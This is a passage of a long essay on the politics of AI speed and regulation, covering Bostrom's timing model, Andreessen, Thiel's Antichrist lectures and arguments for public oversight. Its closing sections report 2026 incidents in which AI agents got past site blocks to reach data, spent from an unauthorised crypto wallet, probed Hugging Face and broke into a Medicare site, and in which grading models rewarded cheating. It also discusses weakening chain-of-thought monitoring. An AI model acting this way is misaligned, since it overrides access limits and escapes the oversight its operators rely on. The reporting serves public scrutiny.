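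In practice people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m without superintelligence (1/40) and n with it (1/1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 0.105. The best wait is then about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, about eight months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

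These waits depend heavily on m. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, which in effect assumes that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die every year. The real figure is about 62 million, because most deaths come late in life. With the real death rate, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to about eleven years, or a little less after allowing for the ageing of the present population.

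Bostrom's fuller models are less sensitive to this, partly because they give less weight to distant years. In them, safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, so he recommends building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch soon if a system passes and to wait if it keeps failing.

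He also says a pause could do harm if it came too early, drove research into secret military programmes, required oppressive enforcement or never ended. He finds it less risky for a leading developer to use up its own lead than for a government to impose a moratorium. But he says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that a planned analysis centred on extinction risk may never get done.

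The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's conclusion is closer to a compromise than Häggström suggests, and it only partly supports Andreessen. Bostrom would hurry because superintelligence could end ageing, but he accepts that anything so powerful might kill everyone, whereas Andreessen expects revolutionary benefits from AI with only the risks of an ordinary technology.

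### Does caution have to delay the cures?

The calculation of 6 million lives assumes that delaying AI delays all its benefits. Much medical AI doesn't need the largest general models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised program that can't plan or act on its own, and a limit on training frontier models wouldn't affect programs like it. O'Neill and colleagues want policy to favour tools of this kind over systems that act independently. Frontier models may still find treatments that specialised programs would miss, so slowing them could lead to deaths, but the calculation should count only the deaths that those extra treatments would prevent. New drugs also have to go through clinical trials, which take years however quickly a computer finds the drugs.

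Not all rules cause delay. Reporting an accident takes a few people a few days. Even a test that held back every model for a month would lose a twelfth as many lives as a year's delay, about 500,000 in the 10% case, and it would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.006 percentage points. Delay itself can save lives. In the early 1960s an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had approved it. Rules might even speed up progress if they prevent an accident that turns the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped to turn it against nuclear power.

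### An investor's argument

Andreessen has kept to his position since 2023. *The Little Tech Agenda*, which he and Horowitz published in July 2024, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Their firm, a16z, now a major campaign donor, has repeated the bootleggers argument in its policy writing, and on 1 January 2026 it re-released a conversation between the two men about the manifesto. Andreessen has also moved closer to government. He sits on the president's science and technology council and a Pentagon advisory body, and in July 2026 he joined a working group at the Federal Reserve, according to a Polish profile, Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026).

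In spring 2026 Andreessen called stories about AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. This follows his 2023 argument that machines create jobs by lowering prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that in May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI workers never get drunk, get sick or file complaints with the personnel department. The two statements can both be true, since new kinds of work may appear, but the better AI gets at every kind of work, the less employers will pay people to do it. When Rogan asked him to sell AI to the public, he compared it to alchemy that turns sand into thought and, as Spider's Web complained, gave no example of anyone it would help. That is a weak answer, because his claim that delay costs lives depends on which deaths AI would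 prevent and how soon.

Critics often reply that Andreessen stands to make money from unregulated AI. His own argument exposes him to this criticism, since he wrote that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for spreading AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger", and by that standard he is one too. Techdirt's Mike Masnick adds that Andreessen, who champions "little tech", has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest incumbents.

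None of this refutes Andreessen. Anyone can divide six million by 8.2 billion, and a fixed cost weighs more on a small company no matter who says so. His financial interest matters for claims that readers have to take on his word, such as his account of the private meetings in Washington and his forecasts of what AI will cure. It is also a reason to check what he leaves out, and neither essay includes an estimate of the risk.

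## Peter Thiel on democracy, stagnation and world government

Peter Thiel takes the danger of AI more seriously than Andreessen does, but he opposes strict control of AI because he is more afraid of the people who would impose it. He reached this position over about seventeen years, starting from objections to democracy that had nothing to do with AI.

### Freedom against democracy

In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, the online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, Thiel explained why he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. By freedom he mainly meant free markets, low taxes and a small state. He had argued for these since he was a student at Stanford, and had concluded that "capitalism simply is not that popular with the crowd". The financial crisis seemed to him to confirm this conclusion. In his account, government guarantees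 had encouraged reckless borrowing, and the government responded by borrowing more and expanding its role.

Most of the outrage was over one sentence, in which Thiel wrote that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms, because both groups were "notoriously tough for libertarians". In a later note he said that he had only observed a gap between men's and women's voting, that nobody should lose the vote, and that it was absurd to suggest anyone would take it from women. He added that he had little hope voting would make things better.

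Thiel's remark about women has some empirical support. The economists John Lott and Lawrence Kenny found in 1999 that American states spent more after women gained the vote. But the economist Grant Miller found in 2008 that local spending on public health also rose, and that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Thiel considers only the loss to libertarians. He also calls the 1920s the last decade in which Americans could be genuinely optimistic about politics, although Prohibition was in force throughout and most black southerners could not vote.

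Switzerland, New Zealand and Denmark usually come near the top of the yearly index of human freedom that the Cato Institute itself helps to publish. All three are democracies with welfare states, so democracy and freedom do not exclude each other. Democracy does make some libertarian policies hard to pass, but that is a smaller claim than Thiel's. Some libertarians who share his complaint still want to stay and argue, as Horovitz does in *Peter Thiel Is Mostly Right About the Problem*. The lawyer Teri Kanefield, in *Libertarians*, objects to the idea of freedom itself, asking whether it includes the right to build a factory and dump toxins into the air and water. The neighbours' freedom depends on a rule against dumping, and people harmed by an AI product they never chose to use depend on rules in the same way.

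### The exits

Since Thiel did not expect to win elections, he looked for ways out of politics. He described "a deadly race between politics and technology" and named three places where technology might win. The first was the internet, where PayPal had set out to create a currency beyond any government's control. The second was outer space, which he didn't expect to be ready before the second half of this century. The third was seasteading, or building floating settlements in international waters. Thiel had given money to the Seasteading Institute, founded by the activist Patri Friedman. He thought seasteading technology was more tentative than the internet but far more realistic than space travel.

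Thiel's proposed escapes from politics have not gone well. In 2019 the Thai navy towed away a floating cabin off Phuket where an American and his Thai partner had been trying out seasteading. In June 2025 Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that Elon Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political refuge, because the government and its AI would follow the settlers there.

*Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (Chait, 2016) recounts that Thiel spoke for Donald Trump at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. He later paid for much of J.D. Vance's Senate campaign. Critics on the left see this as the same contempt for voters, and Jacobin's *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy* (2025) accuses him of treating popular accountability as a weakness to overcome. He could fairly answer that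 someone who can't leave a political system has to fight within it. But because he can finance a Senate campaign, he loses little by having no hope in voting.

### Stagnation

Thiel thought technology was advancing slowly, which made the race look closer. His central claim in *The End of the Future*, published in National Review in October 2011 and quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies*, is that progress "has fallen short in many domains" compared with the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s. Passenger travel had become slower since Concorde retired in 2003. Energy had not become cheap, President Nixon's war on cancer was forty years old, and typical American wages had barely grown since 1973. Computers were the main exception to this slow progress.

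Thiel blamed stagnation on political hostility to technology, a public that knew little science, and sciences so specialised that outsiders couldn't tell whether they were making progress. He granted that governments can advance science, as the Manhattan Project did, but complained that today a letter from Einstein "would get lost in the White House mail room". He also thought stagnation damages politics, because when the economy isn't growing, one group can gain only at another's expense.

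The economic record partly supports Thiel. The economist Robert Gordon estimates that American productivity, after allowing for extra machines and better-educated workers, grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as in the fifty years before. His estimates don't identify the cause. Regulation may explain much of the trouble with nuclear power, but researchers may also have used up the easier discoveries. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply hosted by the University of Washington, accepts Thiel's point about sclerotic institutions but argues that small advances add up, and that the internet and AI are already changing economies and governments.

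AI is the best evidence that the slowdown Thiel describes is ending, but in 2025 he still rated it only about as important as the internet of the late 1990s. In February 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that people expected AI to solve every problem in the US Mathematical Olympiad within three to five years. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the international contest about a year and a half later. Thiel also sees the habit of using "technology" to mean only computers, and now only AI, as a symptom of stagnation. He pointed out that in the 1960s the word also covered new medicines, spaceships and supersonic planes.

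### The Antichrist lectures

Thiel gave four closed-door lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. Recordings leaked, and he repeated the series in Paris, Rome and, in autumn 2026, Nashville. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a tyrant who rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel grew up Lutheran and studied under the Catholic thinker René Girard at Stanford. According to Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, about thirty years ago an Austrian theologian introduced him to the apocalyptic ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazis.

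Thiel's argument starts with two stories written around 1900, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and one by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist takes over the world. Neither explains convincingly how he does it. He gives hypnotic speeches and everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation. Once people believe that a technology could kill everybody, they may accept a single world authority to prevent it, and an ambitious leader can win power by talking about Armageddon all the time. The leader would promise "peace and safety", a phrase Thiel takes from St Paul, and then stop science to keep that promise.

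In the first lecture, Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" rather than a mad scientist, and said that it is "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who wants an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In the second lecture, he added Nick Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s. He exempted Marc Andreessen because "the Antichrist is popular", according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*.

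In Nashville, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI (Tuddenham (2026), *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, based on recordings obtained by Politico). The charge against Obama would apply to any elected politician, since most of a politician's job is responding to voters' concerns.

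### Catastrophe and tyranny without the theology

Thiel also made this argument in secular terms on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. He said that people who list existential risks such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI should add "a one-world totalitarian government", which he finds at least as frightening. Trying to avoid one kind of danger may lead humanity into the other.

Thiel presents this as an overlooked risk, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which would include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. In 2019 Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance as ways the world might survive a technology that let small groups cause mass destruction, and warned that such powers could entrench a despot. Thiel told Cowen that the remedy, which would include control of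 computing power, "sounds to me at least as scary as the AI".

Whether Thiel is right depends partly on how likely a world authority is to become a permanent tyranny, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, that a world authority would cut it to 2%, and that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The authority removes 8 percentage points of risk. If it has a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it adds the equivalent of 12.5 points of extinction risk, and Thiel is right to refuse. If that chance is 5%, it adds only 2.5 points, and refusing is a mistake. Thiel dislikes such estimates and told the audience that he was no "p(doom)" rationalist, meaning someone who puts a probability on doom. But "at least as scary" is already a rough estimate, and he gives little reason for it.

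Thiel grants that AI is dangerous. He told Cowen that apocalyptic fears about it "deserve to be taken seriously", and he worried that AI favours a few huge players, might help the Chinese Communist Party control opinion, or might push China to invade Taiwan before it fell too far behind. He would support AI even if it replaced workers instead of helping them, because he thinks the world is heading for disaster without new technology. He said he was "much more worried about the humans trying to stop the AI" than about AI destroying humanity. He added that any force strong enough to stop AI is probably strong enough to destroy the world.

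Cowen objected that collapse into feudal disorder seems more likely than a world state, since it is hard to imagine even China taking over India. Thiel replied that he would have expected chaos after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States instead got the Patriot Act and close monitoring of people and money.

The Patriot Act is Thiel's best example, but it also suggests a reply. Congress passed it six weeks after terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, while years of warnings about terrorism had produced nothing comparable. The reviewer in Reason connects Thiel's argument with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow in emergencies. On that theory, an actual AI disaster would help a would-be tyrant far more than Yudkowsky's warnings do. Somebody who fears emergency powers therefore has a reason to want modest rules that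 make such a disaster less likely.

### Whose tools would the tyrant use?

Thiel's company Palantir makes software that lets government agencies join separate databases and search them, and its customers include American intelligence, military and immigration agencies. In his 2025 interview with Thiel, Douthat suggested that a ruler who froze technology in the name of safety might be perfectly happy with what Palantir had built so far. Thiel answered that there were many possible scenarios and that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing. He then returned to stagnation, arguing that the world had already been submitting to a cult of safety for fifty years.

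That doesn't answer Douthat. In his third lecture, Thiel himself named "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as parts of an Antichrist-like system, and governments use software like Palantir's to trace people and money. Smiley (2026) goes further in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, writing for Baptist News Global that Thiel's wealth, influence and surveillance technology make him a top candidate. The better defence of Palantir is that its software can restrict who sees which records and log what they do. Such logs protect people only if a judge, a journalist or an elected committee can act on them, so this defence relies on the democratic institutions in which Thiel has little hope.

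From the right, Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a tyrant would fear the next breakthrough when technology had made him powerful. Japan offers a possible answer. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended its civil wars, they restricted gunmaking and most foreign contact until American warships arrived in 1853. A ruler without rivals gains little from new weapons and may lose his position to whoever invents them, and a world state would have no foreign warships to worry about. Thiel's frozen tyranny is therefore conceivable, but, as Douthat points out, it would presumably keep every existing surveillance tool.

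Reason's reviewer still finds the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Thiel distrusts global taxation and financial surveillance, opposes Catholics who want the state to enforce religious ideals, and tells listeners to think for themselves instead of giving them a programme. But the reviewer also notes that Thiel mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the CIA of the Cold War, when "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". Thiel attributes the same reasoning to the Antichrist, with climate change as the threat instead of communism. He partly recognises this problem. He told Cowen that anti-communism was once the *katechon*, the biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back, but that after 1989 it became a project for governing the world. He considers the United States a candidate for both *katechon* and Antichrist.

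### Catholic replies and the pope on AI

Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, and two Catholic universities linked to the event denied any involvement. Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI, wrote an essay asking whether Thiel should be burned at the stake for heresy. Independent en Español's *Peter Thiel, cofundador de Palantir y aliado de Trump* reports Benanti's argument that Thiel describes a society that cannot govern itself, where an elite must impose a technocratic order to avert the apocalypse. On this view, Benanti argued, democracy among equal citizens is already dead. The charge fits Thiel's 2009 essay better than the lectures, in which he does not want such an order and says, though to an invited audience, that people must choose for themselves.

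In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe, a researcher at his investment firm, published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in the religious journal First Things. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI secretly believed the end was near and suspected that Hans Küng, a liberal Swiss theologian who sought a common ethic for all religions, was the Antichrist. Their evidence is mostly hints. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI’s Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* objects that the argument can't be disproved because it counts every silence as confirmation. It adds that Benedict received Küng for four hours in 2005 and praised his global ethic. Thiel and Wolfe also leave out Benedict's 2009 encyclical, *Caritas in Veritate*, which called for "a true world political authority" to deal with matters such as disarmament, food and the environment. Benedict wanted law and local self-government to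 limit this authority, but his support for it makes him an awkward ally against world government.

Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, complained that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel. The complaint fits the lectures much better than the July essay. Lichtenberg reads a good deal about AI rules into the essay, which mentions AI once, in a list of young people's fears. He argues more convincingly that if people who regulate AI are soldiers of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss with them whether a particular rule is any good. He adds that Solovyov distrusted people who bent religion to political ends.

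Pope Leo XIV fits Thiel's description of the Antichrist poorly. Thiel's Antichrist talks constantly about Armageddon, whereas Leo warns people against taking machines for more than they are. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Leo wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'*. He asks companies for ethical safeguards because, if machines can't be responsible, the people who build and use them are. He is not trying to stop science, and in 2025 he told AI developers that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation.

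### From national rules to a world state

Thiel has to explain how ordinary regulation could lead to world government, and his most plausible explanation comes from his remarks on medicine. Asked why no country had become a haven for daring biotechnology, he told Cowen that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has "a global stranglehold". Few governments want looser rules than the FDA's, and companies that can't sell in America often can't recover their costs. One country's regulator can therefore set standards for much of the world without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act could have the same effect if companies find it cheaper to build one compliant product for everyone.

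But the FDA has approved drugs for decades, and this has not led to a world drug agency. A country that disagrees with the FDA can approve a medicine itself, and some do. Aviation has more common rules, since nearly every country follows safety standards set through a United Nations agency, but that agency has no police, and national authorities license the pilots. The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not cover national defence. Harmonised rules can be stifling, as Thiel says, without giving anyone the power to rule the world.

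Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Thiel's claim that a force able to stop AI could destroy the world. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and the international agency that inspects civilian reactors has no soldiers. Thiel could reply that the inspections work only because great powers stand behind them, and that some of those powers have bombed suspected weapons sites. That is true, but those powers had their arsenals before the inspections began. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need more intrusive checks, especially if training one became cheap, so anyone proposing a ban should answer his worry about enforcement. That worry has little bearing on a law that requires a company to report an accident to its own government.

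### Thiel, Land and the effective accelerationists

Thiel's distrust of democracy overlaps with Land's neoreaction, and both men like a world of many states that people can leave. Land, however, thinks capital is in control, whereas Thiel warned in 2009 against supposing that technology "has a momentum or will of its own". In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, an earlier interview with Cowen, he similarly refused to name an indicator that would mark the end of stagnation because, he said, the future depends on what people do. Thiel therefore has to treat regulation as a real threat, and he spends money on politics accordingly.

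Thiel shares Verdon's fear that AI will concentrate power, but doubts his remedy of open-source AI. When Cowen asked whether he would bet on it, Thiel said it might help, but added that the free operating system Linux had not changed much for Microsoft. He also has less faith than Verdon in AI itself, and wants new medicines and machines as well. His position on human survival is hard to place. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said yes.

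## The case for public oversight of AI

Thiel fears the people who might take control of AI more than he fears AI itself. Supporters of public oversight reply that a few managers and investors at the leading companies already control it, and that the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Safety advocates, who include many people who build AI, mainly fear what the technology might do. Democratic critics, most of them on the left, care more about who makes the decisions, and some would object to this concentration of control even if AI turned out to be perfectly safe.

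### Why safety advocates distrust self-regulation

Safety advocates start from the gap in Hayek's argument, which is that an AI system can harm people who never bought it and so can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. The best accelerationist answer is that the developer may still lose its reputation, but that depends on the victims finding out what happened.

Often only the developer can explain an accident involving an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The agent leaves a log of what it did, which often includes its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reports draw largely on public data, which leaves out the chain of thought and the browsing history. Investigators would need both records, which the developer holds.

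Safety advocates also argue that some mistakes can't be undone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, believes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would wipe out humanity. Releasing a model's weights is a more ordinary example, since a company can't recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

These arguments support different rules. If harm to outsiders were the only problem, liability would be enough, as Guillaume Verdon says. But victims can't sue over harm they can't trace, so the information gap is a reason to require disclosure and independent testing as well. Only the danger of irreversible mistakes justifies stopping a company before it has hurt anyone, so the dispute over licences and bans depends on how real that danger is.

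### Amodei's case for binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He accepts some of the accelerationist case, including Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

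For these reasons he thought in 2023 and 2024 that detailed rules would miss the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can easily go to items that matter very little while the biggest risks aren't on the list. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping legislators could use the evidence to decide what to regulate.

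Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He expects biological risks to follow, and perhaps AI systems that escape control.

He proposes to treat frontier models like airliners, which need Federal Aviation Administration approval. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the testers found an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be officials or private bodies that the government licenses and inspects. Companies would also have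 to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

On medicine, Amodei sounds more like Andreessen. He wants drug regulators to move faster, because a typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the process and AI may soon produce many more candidates. He suggests that regulators prepare now to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and larger trials. A government could therefore slow the release of the most powerful AI models and still shorten the wait for new drugs.

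His evidence has a weakness that follows from his own argument. Anthropic built the model, tested it and judged it dangerous, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. The company would also sell into the market that the rules created. Independent tests would help with both problems, but less so if the tests are poor, as some safety advocates think they are.

### The demand for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think no test could make superintelligence safe to build with current methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI models through training instead of designing them, and so can't know or choose what goals the models will end up with. A superintelligence with strange aims would have no reason to spare humans, and its makers would get only one attempt to build it safely. They therefore want every country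 to stop trying to build it. They propose international monitoring of powerful chips, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 for anyone who isn't monitored. In late 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips and forbids research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

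The computer scientist David Krueger reaches a similar conclusion by a more political route. Krueger helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and left after about six months, partly because he thinks safety testing is immature and gives false assurance. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is "more likely than not" on the present course. He argues that this could happen without a robot uprising, because companies that let AI make their decisions will beat companies that don't. People will therefore hand over one decision after another until the owners are rich on paper and decide nothing. This is very close to Land's forecast, but Krueger, who named his organisation Evitable, thinks governments can prevent it.

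Krueger wants governments to get rid of giant data centres, recent chips and the most advanced chipmaking methods, but leave ordinary computers alone. He argues that this is less oppressive than restricting how people use dangerous systems. Once such a system exists, he expects a freely downloadable equivalent within about a year, and restricting its use would then require monitoring everybody's computer. Removing a small number of very large facilities would not require that surveillance.

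Mattila, who distrusts both doomsday predictions and state power, objects that people who want to limit basic freedoms must first show how the catastrophe would happen. He doubts that AI could take over villages that still lack basic technology, and asks why humans couldn't switch it off. Krueger replies that people who don't adopt AI will lose power to those who do. He compares switching AI off to giving up fossil fuels, which is possible in principle but requires agreement among people who profit from continuing. Mattila admits that he now finds one part of the story more believable because he already sees people, himself included, leaving personal choices to ChatGPT.

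Krueger concedes that nobody knows what the disaster would look like, and he gives no calculation to support his estimate of "more likely than not". The case for a halt depends heavily on that estimate. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many people now living as would die because of the delay, and a twenty-year halt would have to cut it by about 1.5 points. Someone who shares Krueger's estimate will think the halt easily worthwhile. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% can't justify it in this way, but could still support Amodei's tests, which would cause a much shorter delay.

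### Speed as a political choice

Democratic critics ask why companies should make the decision at all. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the astrophysicist Adam Becker's book about Silicon Valley, compares the hope of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with alchemy. Renaissance alchemists promised wealth and eternal life, and the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his subjects' money on their search for the Philosopher's Stone without giving them any say.

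Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that when Elon Musk's company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, much of its pitch rested on the claim that superintelligence is close. If superintelligence will solve every human problem, building it as fast as possible becomes a moral duty, whatever resources it uses up. Maréchal objects that politicians and journalists now treat the coming transformation as a settled fact, to which everybody else can only adapt. She borrows the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's phrase "coup from above" to describe what the believers are doing.

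O'Neill and colleagues find effective accelerationists' faith in markets more worrying than their faith in technology, because competition and profit reward speed whether or not it is safe or fair. O'Neill and colleagues would govern AI as a commons, a resource that its users manage together, and cap the energy and materials it consumes.

The strongest argument for public oversight is that the pace of AI depends not only on how much investors put in but also on public decisions about electricity grids, building permits, taxes, copyright and chip exports. Governments speed AI up or slow it down whenever they make one of these decisions. An accelerationist can reply that millions of people effectively vote for AI by choosing its products every day, but those choices only show that people find the products useful. Liking a chatbot does not mean agreeing to a data centre next door or to the automation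 of a neighbour's job.

However, the argument doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed, since voters may choose rapid development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that more than 20 governments backed a call for control of frontier models in September 2026. President Trump, who had also won an election, attacked such calls in his speech at the United Nations, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*.

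Farrell's comparison with alchemy has also become weaker in one respect, because the alchemists never made gold, whereas AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. The investors' stranger beliefs, such as the hope of uploading their minds, are a good reason not to let them decide alone, but they don't show that the technology is hype.

### Where the two camps part

Many democratic critics distrust talk of extinction as much as they distrust e/acc. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Safety advocates such as Yudkowsky come from several of these movements, so the label places people who fear superintelligence in the same tradition as people who want it. In their 2024 paper, Gebru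 and Torres trace that tradition to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can test a system meant to do everything, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) describes an emerging "technofascism". He sees its clearest form in Palantir, Thiel's data company, and thinks its software matters more than its owners' manifestos. He also notes that when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it devoted 92 of the prospectus's 300 pages to risk factors and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". He thinks estimating the probability of doom has become an industry standard.

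A prospectus is poor evidence that AI companies warn of danger to promote their products, because American securities law requires companies to list what could go wrong. That suspicion also can't explain the warnings of Yudkowsky, who wants to close the industry down. It is more plausible when a company's warnings make its product sound powerful. In those cases, as with Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers, the rules a company accepts are better evidence of its motives than what it says.

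*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. MIRI calls for worldwide controls and an "off switch". DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that safety advocates leave the decisions to experts and sideline democratic debate. They also claim that all three outlooks treat the future as fixed. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples, since an off switch and a right of refusal both assume that people can choose.

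The two camps' concerns call for different rules. A rule that applies only above a computation threshold would miss a small program that wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments, and a rule against biased hiring software would do nothing about superintelligence. Each camp fears that the other's cause will take up legislators' attention. But both have reason to want incident reports and independent inspectors, and Krueger and DAIR both propose refusing to build some systems.

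### Did developers correct their own failures in 2026?

Accelerationists say that companies fix their mistakes without being told to. This requires a company to notice the failure, tell the people it affected, repair the fault and bear enough of the harm to care.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, on 26 June, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September. In both cases, the logs show that the model questioned whether it should do this before it went ahead.

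The most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face weeks later. According to Mint's *'Jailbreak-like...'*, an independent researcher then found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing the site in May. OpenAI replied that its incident report had already covered the May activity, and neither side found evidence linking it to the July attack. The researcher still thinks that catching the May activity at the time could have prevented what followed, and OpenAI has said that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

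Unnoticed faults can also get worse. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and they often use another AI model to mark the agents' work. In the hospital case, the marking model did not consistently treat the behaviour as wrong. Yoshua Bengio, the neural network pioneer, explained in September that an agent is rewarded when the marker misses its cheating, so it becomes more likely to cheat again. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a marking model tried to submit fraudulent reports.

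Monitoring may also become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of its model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

### The Medicare breach

At a press conference in New York in 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The site blocked the agent several times before it found a way round. It then read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government and had then written to a public mailbox.

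Documents that the government later gave to parliament allow a fuller timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
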